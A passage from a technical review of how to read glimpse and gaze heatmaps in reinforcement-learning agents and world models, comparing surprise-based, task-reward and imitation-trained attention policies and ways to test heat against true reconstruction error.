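The ratio between two positions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their expected rewards. A position whose expected reward is 0.001 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely. A difference of 0.005 makes it 148 times as likely, and a difference of 0.01 about 22,000 times. The 84-by-84 scene in PhysEnv has 7,056 positions. If one position's expected reward is 0.01 higher than all the others', it gets 76% of the total probability. If it is 0.02 higher, it gets more than 99.99%.

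In the example of the wall, the enemy and the light, the light's expected error is 0.10 higher than the enemy's, so the enemy's probability is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The wall's is far smaller, but both look black on any ordinary colour scale. A reader could easily conclude that the agent was as sure of the enemy as of the wall, even though the expected error was 0.40 for the enemy and 0.01 for the wall.

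Real heatmaps may be less extreme than this. The effect of the 0.001 depends on the scale of the rewards, and a network trained on a limited number of glimpses only approximates the best policy. The glimpse agent also collects rewards over many steps, so it might gain by not looking at an enemy until the error there has grown. Still, Sahni and Isbell report that late in training, the agent puts all its probability near an enemy once it has found one.

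The window's size affects the map too. For a 4-by-4-pixel enemy away from the edges, 324 positions of the 21-by-21 window contain the whole enemy. If nothing else nearby adds to the error, all 324 earn the same reward, and the ideal policy spreads its probability evenly over them. A wide bright patch may therefore reflect the size of the window, even when the agent has the enemy's position exactly right.

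### Maps of expected information gain

Another kind of map shows *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an agent's beliefs about some quantity would change if it looked at a place. Rangrej and Clark (2021), in *Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes*, produced such maps for an image classifier that sees a picture only through a series of small glimpses. The classifier has an internal state, but it works on still pictures and has no model of movement. For each position $l$ it computes

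$$\text{EIG}(l) = \mathbb{E}_{p(g \mid l, h)}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(y \mid g, l, h)\,\|\,p(y \mid h)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $y$ is the type of object in the picture, and $g$ is what a glimpse at $l$ might show. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The model generates 20 possible versions of the whole picture, as features instead of pixels. For each version, it updates a copy of its internal state as if it had seen the content at $l$, and measures how much its probabilities for "bird", "automobile" and so on change. It averages the 20 results for each position and looks at the position with the highest average.

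These maps are easier to read than a glimpse heatmap in one respect. The model computes a value for every position before picking the largest, so the map also shows the second-best position. Rangrej and Clark found that the maps often had several peaks. In one example, activity faded as the model settled on "bird", and in a failed case it persisted to the end. A cold area means that the model expects nothing it might see there to change its answer. An area full of unpredictable detail could still be cold if the detail had no bearing on the type of object.

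Current systems use the same principle with different quantities. *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026) picks the robot viewpoint with the largest predicted fall in the entropy of a map, weighted by the task. An area can therefore be cold because it is irrelevant to the task, even if the robot knows little about it. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) uses a recurrent world model to imagine several next observations and averages how much each would reduce uncertainty. It then chooses actions with probability proportional to this gain. Under this rule, two options with gains of 0.400 and 0.395 would be almost equally likely, while the exponential rule with a weight of 0.001 would give the first a probability of 99.3%.

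Expected information gain does not solve the problem of the unseen enemy, because the calculation covers only possibilities that the model generates. If none of Rangrej and Clark's 20 versions contained a certain object, the chance of finding that object would add nothing to the map. In a related result, accuracy fell when they replaced their flexible generator with one that could represent only a single cluster of possibilities. They attribute the drop to the simpler generator's failure to cover all the pictures that fit what the model had seen.

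### Do world models estimate their own uncertainty well?

All these maps depend on a model's estimate of its own uncertainty. Recent tests of those estimates have given mixed results in latent world models, which make predictions in a compressed internal state.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, tested a case much like the unseen corner. They trained four world models in a first-person maze, then opened a sealed door onto a room built of familiar walls. They scored each uncertainty measure on how well it separated views of the new room from views of the old maze, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. On the world model DreamerV3, the entropy of the prediction scored 0.31, one-step prediction error 0.10 and reconstruction error 0.06. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that the measures usually showed less uncertainty in the new room than in the places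 where the model had trained. Disagreement among several separately trained models also scored below chance, at 0.21.

The pattern did not hold for every model. Entropy scored 0.75 on one of the other models, and an added uncertainty network scored 0.85 on another. But the DreamerV3 result is a bigger problem for surprise-based maps than the unseen enemy. The enemy would have produced a large error if the agent had looked. In the new room, the error was low even after the agent looked, so an agent rewarded for error would have had little reason to return. However, these scores are for whole camera views, and no one has run the same test on a glimpse heatmap.

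Wen and colleagues' remedy is to make the model track how much evidence supports each prediction. If $S$ is the amount of evidence, the model's doubt is $2/(2+S)$, so 198 units of evidence give a doubt of 0.01 and 2 units give 0.5. Two equally sharp predictions can then differ in doubt. By their analysis, a standard DreamerV3 in effect assigns 198 units to every prediction, even in situations it has never encountered. Their method adds a training penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero unless the model's experience supports it. The resulting measure scored between 0.77 and 0.96 on the new room across the four models.

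Uncertainty estimates can also fail as a model predicts further ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer-style models on four simulated control tasks. They trained five extra networks to predict the next internal state and used the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. They let the world model run for 50 steps without new observations. From unfamiliar starting points, disagreement began high but quickly fell to its normal level, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The model's imagined states appeared to drift towards situations common in training, where the five networks agreed. When real observations kept correcting the model, the initially high error fell.

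A glimpse agent may face the same risk with an enemy it hasn't checked for many steps. If the memory drifts towards a typical arrangement of the room, the remembered enemy could be in the wrong place while the heatmap over its real position goes cold. The Dynamic Memory Map stores a grid rather than a single compressed state, so it might not behave this way. Berger and colleagues' results don't show whether it does.

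There is also evidence that a model can learn to map its own errors. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) added a network to a video model that predicts what a robot's camera will see. The added network estimates the probability that each small part of the predicted video is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. One version is trained to minimise $(\hat{q} - y)^2$, where $\hat{q}$ is the estimate and $y$ is 1 if that part was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. On average this penalty is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, so training discourages overconfidence. On recorded robot videos the estimates were well calibrated, and the resulting heatmaps highlighted regions where the video model had generated false content.

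Mei and colleagues' network learned from the error in every part of every video. A researcher could use the full scenes in Sahni and Isbell's recordings to train a similar network on the frozen memory map, then compare its accuracy estimates with the glimpse heatmap. The comparison would reveal any corner that was cold on the heatmap but had low estimated accuracy. The flickering light would also have low estimated accuracy, so to find the places worth a glimpse, the researcher would need to estimate how much error remains after looking.

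## Comparing the heatmap with the true state in two small environments

Sahni and Isbell compared the agent's reconstruction with the true state and tracked where the agent moved its window during training. The reconstruction was more accurate when the agent chose its glimpses based on surprise than when it used any of three other methods. Choosing by surprise also led the agent to stop looking at things it had learned to predict, so it could reconstruct an object correctly even though the object was dark on the heatmap.

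### Four ways to place the window

The gridworld gives the agent a code for the contents of each square (avatar, wall, enemy or goal). PhysEnv gives colour images, and its objects move in more varied ways. In Du and Narasimhan's original games, about ten boxes and circles move around a room with up to three inner walls, and the objects' speeds and rotations change between episodes.

For each environment, Sahni and Isbell trained the memory and the glimpse agent on recorded scenes and moves. In PhysEnv, they used 500,000 steps, and the window showed 6.25% of the scene at a time. They also trained three memories of the same design, each with a different rule for placing the window. They tested all four memories on 25 consecutive observations from each of six unseen episodes, measuring the average error per pixel between the reconstruction and the full scene, including the parts outside the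 window.

| Glimpse policy | Where the window goes | Gridworld error | PhysEnv error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Where the agent expects the most error | 0.00555 | 0.0521 |
| Random | Anywhere, at random | 0.007666 | 0.0614 |
| Task reward | Where looking has led to reward in the game | 0.00827 | 0.0826 |
| Follow | Always on the avatar | 0.01941 | 0.1186 |

The surprise policy had the lowest error in both environments. The follow policy's error was 3.5 times as high in the gridworld and 2.3 times as high in PhysEnv. The random policy had the second-lowest error, which the surprise policy beat by 28% in the gridworld and 15% in PhysEnv. The random policy's reconstructions had streaks and blurs where a moving object had last been in the window, whereas the surprise policy kept such objects in memory over many steps.

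Glimpses trained on task reward did worse than random ones in both environments. The task-reward heatmap was also much more spread out than the surprise heatmap, although both agents had the same entropy bonus. Sahni and Isbell suspect that the game's reward was too unclear for the agent to learn where to look.

The errors in the table could differ for two reasons. Each policy trained its own memory, so the surprise policy may have produced a better world model, or it may just have placed the window better during the test. Sahni and Isbell favour the first explanation, and conjecture that the agent learned better because it met the objects in a helpful order. Running the surprise-trained memory with random glimpses would help separate the two explanations. The advantage would come from the trained memory if the PhysEnv error stayed near 0.0521, and from the placement of the glimpses if it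 rose to about 0.0614.

Sahni and Isbell also measured the error under each policy's window on six test episodes, which bears more directly on the heatmap. The surprise policy had the most error under its window in both environments, the task-reward policy had about as much as the random one, and the follow policy had the least. Yet the surprise policy's reconstruction had less error overall than the random policy's. Since random windows sample the scene roughly evenly, the surprise policy must have been picking places where its own reconstruction was worse than average.

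This is good evidence that heat tends to fall on real errors. But it is an average over whole episodes, and it doesn't show how well the heatmap ranks one place against another at a given step.

### From walls to enemies

In the gridworld, Sahni and Isbell also measured the reconstruction error on each kind of object during training and how often that object appeared in the window. They illustrated the changes with a single test episode, replayed with the agent at different stages of training.

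| Training iteration | Where the heat falls | The reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All over the scene | Resembles nothing in the room |
| 2,000 | On a wall, once the window has found one | Walls improving quickly |
| 11,000 | On the avatar | Avatar improving, walls and goal getting worse |
| 19,000 | On the goal and walls again, for a short time | Avatar correct, enemies inaccurate |
| 21,000 | On an enemy, once the window has found one | Enemies still the main source of error |

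The agent looked at walls first because they are long. A window over a wall covers many wall squares at once, so early in training, looking there reliably revealed a lot of error. As the memory learned to retain the walls' positions, that error shrank, and so did the reward for looking at the walls.

Around iteration 10,000, the glimpses switched to the avatar, which was now harder to predict than a stationary wall. At the peak, more than 70% of glimpses contained the avatar. These gave the step module many examples of how the avatar moves, and the module learned to predict its position from a starting point and its actions. Meanwhile, the errors on the walls and the goal rose again, which Sahni and Isbell attribute to some forgetting.

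Shortly before iteration 20,000, the memory could represent the walls, the avatar and the goal together, and the agent began directing its glimpses at the enemies. Enemies are harder to learn than the avatar because the agent doesn't receive their moves and has to infer their direction from several glimpses. The reconstruction error of all four policies levelled off by iteration 200,000, so this sequence took about the first tenth of those iterations.

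Sahni and Isbell describe this as a natural curriculum that runs from static objects to moving ones. Nobody programmed the order. It results from a reward that shrinks as the memory improves. However, size may matter as much as movement. The goal stays still until the avatar reaches it, yet the agent learned it after the moving avatar. A surprise reward sums the error over every pixel in the window, so a large object with small errors can add more to the reward than a small object with large ones. Repeating the experiment with walls one square long, or with enemies as long as walls, would separate the effects of size and movement.

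### Correct but dark

In the episode from iteration 19,000, the window first covers the avatar at step 8. It almost never returns to the avatar, yet the reconstruction still shows the avatar in exactly the right place. The step module receives every move the avatar makes, so it can update the position without a new observation. A reader who took the heatmap as a record of what the agent knows would wrongly conclude that the agent had lost track of the avatar.

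In this episode, the avatar meets the first two of the three standards for saying that an agent has modelled something, because its position is decodable and persists outside the window. This is an easy case of persistence, though, because the agent receives the avatar's moves. The reconstruction can't show whether the acting agent uses the stored position.

Other objects were dark for different reasons. At iteration 11,000, almost all the heat was on the avatar, and the walls were dark even though the error on them was rising. At iteration 19,000, the reconstruction had the enemies in the wrong places, and the heat was on the goal and the walls. The agent can't direct its window to an enemy whose position it doesn't know. In the episode from iteration 21,000, the window doesn't reach an enemy until step 14, when all the heat gathers around it.

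Earlier heatmaps help to tell these cases apart. The avatar had been bright for thousands of iterations while its error fell, so by iteration 19,000 it was plausibly dark because the agent no longer needed to look at it. The enemies had not yet gone through a similar period. The order of glimpses within an episode also helps, since the avatar went dark after the agent had seen it, while the enemy was dark before the agent had seen it.

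This history is only a guide, because the walls had also been bright before their error rose again. Using it also requires saved copies of the agent from earlier in training, which someone who receives only the finished agent may not have.

The PhysEnv episode on the *hard attention control* page shows how a fully trained agent divides its glimpses. By the time the avatar reaches the first goal, the agent has found four enemies. It then moves its attention window between places where surprise is high, such as where enemies collide with each other or with walls. A collision changes an enemy's direction, so a small error in its remembered position can lead to a large error afterwards. The agent needs to check an enemy less often while it crosses open floor. Heat on this map may therefore mark an event that is hard to predict, and the map can be dark at an enemy's position while the agent is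 still tracking that enemy correctly.

### When a poor reconstruction is good enough

Sahni and Isbell next tested whether the memory helped with playing. They froze the memory and the glimpse agent and trained the acting agent to reach goals while avoiding enemies. In Du and Narasimhan's version of the PhysEnv task, each goal gives a reward of +1 and then reappears at a random place, while a collision with a moving object gives −1 and ends the episode. For comparison, Sahni and Isbell also trained an agent that received the full scene.

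In PhysEnv, the agent that saw the full scene earned the most reward, averaged over five test episodes, followed by the surprise-trained system. The system whose glimpses were trained on task reward did poorly, and the one that followed the avatar failed to learn, probably because it rarely saw where the goals and enemies were. Sahni and Isbell also trained a version without recorded data, in which the memory, the glimpse agent and the acting agent started from scratch and learned together. It did only slightly worse than the version with a pretrained memory.

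The PhysEnv comparison shows that surprise-driven glimpses support better play than following the avatar or training the window on task reward. It leaves out random glimpses, which had come closest to the surprise policy in reconstruction, so the size of the advantage over random glimpses is unknown.

In the gridworld, all the policies earned about the same reward, even though the follow policy's reconstruction error was 3.5 times higher. Sahni and Isbell think the room was so small and the enemies so simple that the task didn't require an accurate picture of the whole state. For example, an agent that knows where the goal is can ignore a distant enemy and dodge a nearby one when it appears. Misplacing an enemy on the far side of the room then increases the reconstruction error without reducing the reward. Good play is therefore weak evidence that an agent has an accurate model of its surroundings.

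Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, found a similar gap between accurate pictures and accurate predictions of reward. They studied Atari world models, which receive whole frames and have no movable window. Each model predicted 60 steps ahead, and a separate detector read the rewards from the predicted frames. Liu and Tang then replaced some of the predicted frames with real ones and measured how much the error in total reward fell.

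| Steps replaced with real frames | Median share of reward error removed |
|---|---|
| Steps around a reward or the end of an episode | 70% |
| The same number of steps, chosen at random | 17% |
| The same number of steps, those with the largest squared pixel error | 15% |

The steps around rewards and endings typically had 0.85 times the pixel error of other steps, but their predicted frames often lacked the small detail that signalled a reward. Replacing these steps worked better than replacing random ones in 39 of the 44 combinations of model and game that passed the reliability checks.

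Liu and Tang's percentages don't apply to a glimpse agent, because Liu and Tang located errors in time and a heatmap locates them in space. But surprise is also a pixel error, so an agent that seeks it may improve large parts of the reconstruction that don't affect reward while neglecting a small detail that does.

### Six episodes and an average over pixels

Six test episodes per environment are too few for firm conclusions about the size of the differences. Even if the surprise policy beat the random policy in all six, two equally good policies would produce a six-to-zero result, in one direction or the other, with a probability of 2 in 64, or about 3%. That might be acceptable for a single comparison, but the surprise policy is compared with three others. A common correction for three comparisons requires a probability below 1.7% for the clearest of them. Six wins out of six would not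 meet that threshold, though seven out of seven would. Sahni and Isbell report only averages, so it isn't clear whether the surprise policy won every episode.

More episodes would make the comparison between these particular trained networks more reliable, but would not show whether the method works consistently, because a network trained from different random starting values can behave differently. The table of errors has one number for each policy and environment and no measure of how much the result varies between training runs.

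The error measure is also a problem, because it adds up error by pixel instead of by object. Suppose a wall covers 80 pixels and an enemy covers 16. If the reconstruction draws the whole wall slightly too faint, with a squared error of 0.1 per pixel, the total is 8. If it leaves out the enemy, with a squared error of 0.4 per pixel, the total is 6.4. The faint wall counts as the worse mistake, although leaving out the enemy is far more dangerous.

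Du and Narasimhan's results show that this can change which model looks better. They compared several models that predict future frames of a physics video, and counted by hand how many objects each model had lost after 20 steps in 15 test videos.

| Model | Error 10 steps ahead | Objects lost |
|---|---|---|
| RCNet, which compresses each frame into one vector | 0.0268 | 1.0 |
| ConvLSTM, which keeps a grid memory | 0.0503 | 0.4 |

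RCNet had about half the pixel error of ConvLSTM but lost more than twice as many objects, so a model can have low pixel error and still lose track of objects. Sahni and Isbell's breakdown by object avoids part of this problem, but they made it only for the gridworld. In PhysEnv, the surprise policy's 15% advantage over random glimpses could come from tracking enemies better, showing walls more sharply, or both.

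The evidence that where the agent looks differs from what it represents is partly visual. The avatar's exact position after step 8 is read by eye from a single episode. The measurements by object add support because they average over more scenes, but they count whatever appeared in the window, including an avatar that was standing beside a wall when the glimpse was aimed at the wall. Sahni and Isbell report no correlation between the heat at a place and the true error there.

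### Measuring heat against error

A researcher could measure that correlation with the scenes Sahni and Isbell already recorded. The agent finds out the error under its window only where it looks, but the researcher has the full scene and can compute the error at every window position. That error is the glimpse agent's reward, so comparing it with the heat at each position tests whether the agent learned what its training rewarded. The researcher should also compare heat and error for each object, using the total heat over all windows that contain the object and the object's error per pixel, so that a long wall doesn't count for more than an enemy.

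Rank correlation suits this comparison because heat is a probability, and its size has no fixed relation to the size of an error. Spearman's version ranks the items by heat and by error, takes the difference $d_k$ between the two ranks of each item, and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ items without ties. The result is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The following numbers are invented, but they resemble the situation at iteration 19,000.

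| Object | Heat | Error per pixel | Heat rank | Error rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Wall | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2 | 3 |
| Enemy | 0.15 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| Avatar | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho$ is 0.4. The heatmap ranks the avatar correctly but puts the enemy, which has the largest error, only third.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ConfAL-WM*, ran a test of this kind on a video model that predicts what a robot's cameras will see. Building on the method of Mei and colleagues, they trained a small network to map where the predictions were likely to be wrong. Across patches of the predicted video, the rank correlation between predicted risk and true error was 0.54. But only a little under a quarter of the 5% of patches with the highest predicted risk were also among the 5% with the largest errors (the shared patches made up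 13% of all the patches in either group). A map can therefore rank patches by error fairly well and still miss most of the worst errors, so a test of glimpse heatmaps should report both the rank correlation and the overlap.

Timing matters more with a glimpse agent because its heatmap controls what the model observes. In Liu and colleagues' test, where the risk map had no such control, risk and error rose and fell together, with a peak correlation of 0.602 at almost no delay. A glimpse agent's window moves to where the error is large, and the glimpse then removes the error. Heat at step 10 could therefore go with a high error at step 10 and a low one at step 11. The researcher should pair each heatmap with the reconstruction from before the glimpse, then repeat the calculation with the error shifted by a few steps in each direction. The same calculation across training would show whether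 error on an object rises before the glimpses move to it, as Sahni and Isbell's account predicts.

The heatmap should also have to predict errors better than a simple rule does. Errors tend to grow the longer a place goes unobserved, so a map of the time since each place was last in the window might predict them well. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) made a similar comparison for a world model of a four-legged robot. It measured the model's uncertainty by the disagreement among five predictors, and its simple rule was the number of steps into the forecast. At 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error and ranked errors better than the simple rule did.

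The same uncertainty greatly underestimated the size of the errors. In the released model at 100 steps, the true value fell within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6% of the time, instead of the expected 68%. Even a glimpse heatmap with a high rank correlation would show only which places the agent was likely to be more wrong about, not how wrong it was about any of them.

Singh treated each whole, non-overlapping trajectory as one independent piece of evidence. A glimpse test should treat each episode the same way. PhysEnv has 7,056 window positions, but neighbouring windows share most of their pixels, and only 16 fit into the scene without overlapping. Consecutive steps are also closely related, so the researcher should compute one correlation per episode, then repeat the whole experiment with several separately trained agents.

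Finally, the results should separate objects that the window has already covered in the episode from those it hasn't. If heat follows expected error, the correlation should be clearly positive for enemies the agent has seen and lost track of. It should be much weaker for enemies the agent has never seen, unless training has taught it where they usually appear. A single correlation for the whole scene would mix the two groups and could make the heatmap look reliable where the agent has no information.

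## How the training objective changes what a gaze map means

A bright patch in a glimpse heatmap marks expected error only if the agent earned reward for finding errors. Other agents learn where to look from the reward for a task, from how well they classify a picture, or by copying a demonstrator, so bright patches in their heatmaps mean something else. These heatmaps, called *gaze maps*, usually count where a window or camera pointed over one episode or thousands, whereas a glimpse heatmap shows the probabilities for a single next glimpse.

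### A robot with no reward for looking

*LEAP* (Gökbakan, Caron and Souères, 2026) trained a simulated robot to cross terrain full of pits, moats and dead ends and reach a goal whose location it did not know. The robot carries a depth camera that can turn 85 degrees to either side and tilt 60 degrees up or down. One policy controls both the body and the camera.

The reward depends only on where the body is. If $\phi(x)$ is the cost of the cheapest safe route from position $x$ to the goal, the reward for progress at step $t$ is

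$$r_t^{\text{progress}} = \frac{\phi(x_{t-1}) - \phi(x_t)}{\phi(x_0^*)}$$

where $x_0^*$ is the terrain's standard starting point. Over an episode the terms in between cancel, leaving $(\phi(x_0) - \phi(x_T))/\phi(x_0^*)$, so only the first and last positions count. Walking to the edge of a pit and back therefore adds nothing. It costs only time, at 0.002 per step, while a fall costs 2.5. The robot takes ten steps a second, so a three-second detour costs 0.06. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, the detour pays for itself if it prevents a fall one time in forty. Looking has value in this design only through such effects on the route.

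The robot stores what it has seen in two *belief maps*, grids centred on its body. The fine map covers 3.2 by 3.2 metres and the coarse one 19.2 by 19.2 metres. Each cell holds an estimate of the ground's height, the uncertainty of that estimate, and counts of how often the camera has observed the cell, the camera has detected the goal there, and the robot has walked there. A fixed geometric calculation fills in the heights, using the camera's known position and angle to assign each depth reading to a cell. Old evidence loses half its weight in about one second on the fine map and about seven seconds on the coarse one.

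The belief maps are an internal state, but LEAP has no learned world model. LEAP fills the maps using fixed geometry, so a researcher can read the remembered heights without a probe or a trained decoder. Reading them does not show which heights the policy uses.

### The best-informed robot stops looking

Gökbakan and colleagues compared the learned gaze with a fixed, level camera, a scripted sweep, and an oracle whose policy also received the true maps of the terrain and goal. They trained each version five times and tested it on 100 unseen layouts of each of five terrain types.

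| Camera control | Success, all terrains | Success, crests | Success, pillars | Gaze map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 34.5% | 2.5% | 97.7% | A single point |
| Scripted sweep | 74.2% | 79.1% | 75.0% | Broad and symmetrical |
| Learned | 92.7% | 93.8% | 98.8% | Mostly forward and down |
| Oracle | 97.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% | Drifts into a corner and stops |

These results come from a simplified body that glides over the terrain. When the same policies steered a simulated four-legged robot that could trip and fall, they ranked in the same order, with success rates of 38%, 79%, 92% and 94%.

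The learned gaze suits the terrain. On crests, the crossings lie below a level camera's view, so the robot has to look down to find them. The sweep also points the camera down, but often at the wrong moment, and the fine belief map may have faded by the time the robot reaches a bridge.

The oracle had the same control over its camera as the robot with the learned gaze, but it didn't need the camera to find its route, so the reward had no effect on where the camera pointed. The policy sets the camera's speed of rotation, so even a slight uncorrected bias to one side would eventually carry the camera to the limit of its range. Of the four versions, the oracle has the most information about the terrain and the least informative gaze map. The bright corner of the map doesn't mark anything of interest, and the oracle has information about the dark areas too.

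The fixed camera's gaze map is also a single point, but on the pillars terrain that robot depended entirely on what its camera saw. The pillars stand at eye level, and the camera turns with the body, so the robot was looking around. The map doesn't show this movement because it plots camera angles relative to the body. A robot that needs its camera can therefore produce nearly the same map as one that doesn't.

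A dark area can also reflect a lack of practice. The learned gaze rarely points steeply upward, because training usually started the robot far from the goal. The goal floats at a random height, so when Gökbakan and colleagues started the robot close by, the goal was sometimes in the area where the robot had not learned to look. The robot ran out of time in 7.7% of these episodes, compared with 0.3% from the full distance.

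### Adding a reward for seeing more

Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, trained a drone with a movable camera both with and without a bonus for the number of small cubes of space that changed from unknown to known at each step. The drone has a memory and a map of nearby obstacles, but no learned world model. In corridors with 30 obstacles, the drone saw 63.4% of the space with the bonus and 43.4% without it, but its success rates were almost the same (94.3% and 95.4%). Much of the extra looking therefore earned the bonus rather than helping the drone fly, although a gaze map alone wouldn't show this.

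With such a bonus, a bright patch marks space the camera has not yet covered, whatever that space contains. In the walled room, the bonus would give an agent no reason to look at the enemy's square again, even after the enemy had moved. An agent that seeks surprise, by contrast, would look back once the enemy became hard to predict.

Other rewards for looking concern the agent's own movements. *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (Shang and Ryoo, 2023) rewards views from which the agent can infer its own action. The gaze map should then be brightest where the agent's moves have visible effects, such as around the avatar. In *Eye, Robot* (2025), a mechanical eye earns reward when its view lets a robot hand correctly predict the action a human demonstrator took. A bright patch in the eye's gaze map marks a view that helps the hand copy the demonstrator.

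### Unexplained gaze in video games

When the task is the only source of reward, the gaze map can be hard to explain. In *Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Querido, Sardinha and Melo (2023) trained an early example, the glimpse-based actor-critic (GBAC), on three video games. GBAC has a memory but no world model, and the game's reward trains both its moves and its glimpses. Like the 2014 agent of Mnih and colleagues, it sees a small sharp patch inside larger, coarser ones. Querido and colleagues compared it with an agent that glimpsed random places and one that saw the whole frame.

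| Game | GBAC | Random glimpses | Whole frame | Where GBAC looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.8 | −20.2 | 19.9 | Slightly above the centre |
| SpaceInvaders | 544 | 467 | 813 | Near the centre, on the lower rows of enemies |
| CarRacing | 641 | 590 | 660 | Spread widely, within borders that don't match the frame's edges |

Querido and colleagues also compared the gaze maps with where they would have looked themselves, and found a match only in SpaceInvaders. In Pong, they expected a person to watch the ball and the paddle they control. They could not explain the CarRacing map. The comparison relies on their own opinion, and they suggest using an eye tracker to make it more systematic.

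The design of the glimpse explains some of the difference in Pong. The largest patch is 160 pixels wide, as wide as the frame, and covers 76% of it, so the agent can see both paddles without pointing the glimpse at either. The part of the network that chooses the move receives the contents of the glimpse but not its position. If the glimpse jumped around, a paddle near the top of it could be at many different heights on the screen. Heat near the centre may therefore reflect the benefit of a steady view rather than the importance of what is there. The lack of a steady view might also be why random glimpses failed so badly in Pong.

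In CarRacing, GBAC scored only 51 points more than random glimpses, and its score had a standard deviation of 57 across three training runs. If the position of the glimpse hardly affects the score, the reward can't shape the gaze map much, and some of the map's features may be accidental. Sahni and Isbell's task-reward agent also had a diffuse heatmap.

### Looking in order to recognise a picture

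The effect of the objective is clearest when the same system learns different tasks and then looks at the same pictures. *Why We Look Where We Look* (Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that sees a still picture sharply only around the points where it has looked. It has no world model. Three versions learned where to look, one to describe the scene, one to classify the type of scene, and one to identify the smallest object. On one picture with a written sign, the describing version looked at the sign, the classifying version looked at it less, and the searching version did not look at it.

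Different objectives can also produce similar maps. The describing version earned reward when its description matched one made from the fully sharp picture. Murlidaran and colleagues trained another version without access to that description, rewarding it for reducing its own uncertainty about what to write. Both versions looked at people, text and important objects about as often as human viewers did, and the second version matched the human pattern slightly better. A reader therefore couldn't tell from a bright patch whether looking there made the model more accurate or only more confident.

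Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, trained a similar system to classify pictures or to label every part of them. It takes four glimpses of a still picture, stores them in a grid-shaped memory, and has no model of movement. If $L_t$ is the error of its answer after glimpse $t$, the reward for the next glimpse is

$$r_t = L_t - L_{t+1}$$

A bright patch therefore marks a place where a glimpse should improve the answer.

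The system looked mostly in a ring around the centre when classifying objects. When labelling whole scenes, it looked further out but seldom at the top or bottom, where there is often only sky or ground. These differences come partly from the pictures, since each task had its own collection. Even a single task had no single correct map. Hassler and colleagues took two copies of the system, trained from different random starting values, and gave both the same pictures and history of glimpses. The places the copies chose to look next were, on average, at least 20% of the picture's width apart.

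The maps also depend on the system that learned them. On object classification, the system was 68.5% accurate with the gaze it had learned for that task and 65.5% with a gaze learned for labelling scenes. A system trained on random glimpses reached only 66.3% with the gaze learned for classification. A bright patch therefore marks a place that is useful to a particular system, given its memory, and another system may benefit less from looking there.

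### Why a place goes dark after a glimpse

People tend not to look back immediately at a place they have just seen, which is called *inhibition of return*. To test whether their system did the same, Hassler and colleagues let it take ten glimpses of each picture and tracked the score that the policy gave to each visited place, measured in standard deviations above the average for the whole picture.

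On all three collections of natural pictures, a place's score rose until the system looked there, dropped sharply right afterwards, and then partly recovered. Some rise and fall would occur anyway, because the system picks places when their scores are high. But the rise was gradual and the drop abrupt, which suggests that the glimpse itself lowered the score. Training did not penalise repeated looks, but a second glimpse at a place just seen in detail probably does little to improve the answer, so it earns little reward.

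A dark patch on the map can therefore mark the part of the picture that the system has just seen most clearly. Training a system to seek surprise has a similar effect. In a moving scene, the heat can return to a patch as the system's memory of it goes out of date. The pictures in FoAViS never change, so the heat's partial return there must have another cause.

The pattern was different when the system had to find one digit among several letters, where all the useful information was in one place. The score of the first place it chose fell from 20.9 to 15.4, still far above the average. From the next glimpse on, the system tended to keep looking at the same place, and the score there fell by at most 1.7. It answered correctly 99.4% of the time, so the heat usually stayed on a digit it had already recognised.

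### When a still camera has a good view

In *ActiveWAM*, Wu, Ge and Li (2026) trained a two-armed robot with a camera on a movable head. The robot learned its arm and head movements by copying demonstrations, so no reward shaped its gaze. It also learned to predict future video, so it has a world model. Learning to make these predictions raised its success rate, but the robot can act without generating them.

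Wu and colleagues compared four ways of controlling the head on 50 simulated tasks, in a test where the head started in an unfamiliar position.

| Head control | Head movement per episode (radians) | Object and goal both in view | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.0 | 61.0% | 45.0% |
| Follow the object | 4.1 | 73.7% | 57.3% |
| Keep object and goal in view, otherwise stay still | 2.5 | 81.0% | 61.0% |
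| Learned | 1.7 | 87.7% | 65.0% |

Of the three controllers that moved the head, the learned one, which can choose to hold still, moved it least and succeeded most often. In 23% of its successful episodes in a harder test that also changed the scene's appearance, it kept a stable view for at least half a second while the arms worked. A gaze map of such an episode would have a small bright spot much like the one LEAP's oracle produces, even though this robot holds still because its view is useful and the oracle's camera stops because the robot has no use for it.

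The robot works from a short window of recent frames, so each new view pushes out an old one. To help it keep using what it had seen, Wu and colleagues also trained it on altered versions of those frames that kept the details relevant to the task. In the harder test, this memory training raised success by 6.6 points with a locked head (from 23.7% to 30.3%) and by 11.6 points with a movable one (from 41.7% to 53.3%). In the other three test conditions, having a movable head changed the benefit by less than two points, so the evidence that memory and head movement reinforce each other comes from one condition.

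Gaze maps are also harder to interpret when the robot learned from demonstrations. The program that produced the demonstrations used exact object outlines and distances, which the robot never receives, and it kept the head still when only a tiny correction was needed. A bright patch on the robot's gaze map may therefore reflect information that only the program had. Wu and colleagues caution that frequent stillness alone doesn't show that the robot has found a new way of observing.

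### World models that learn only what the task needs

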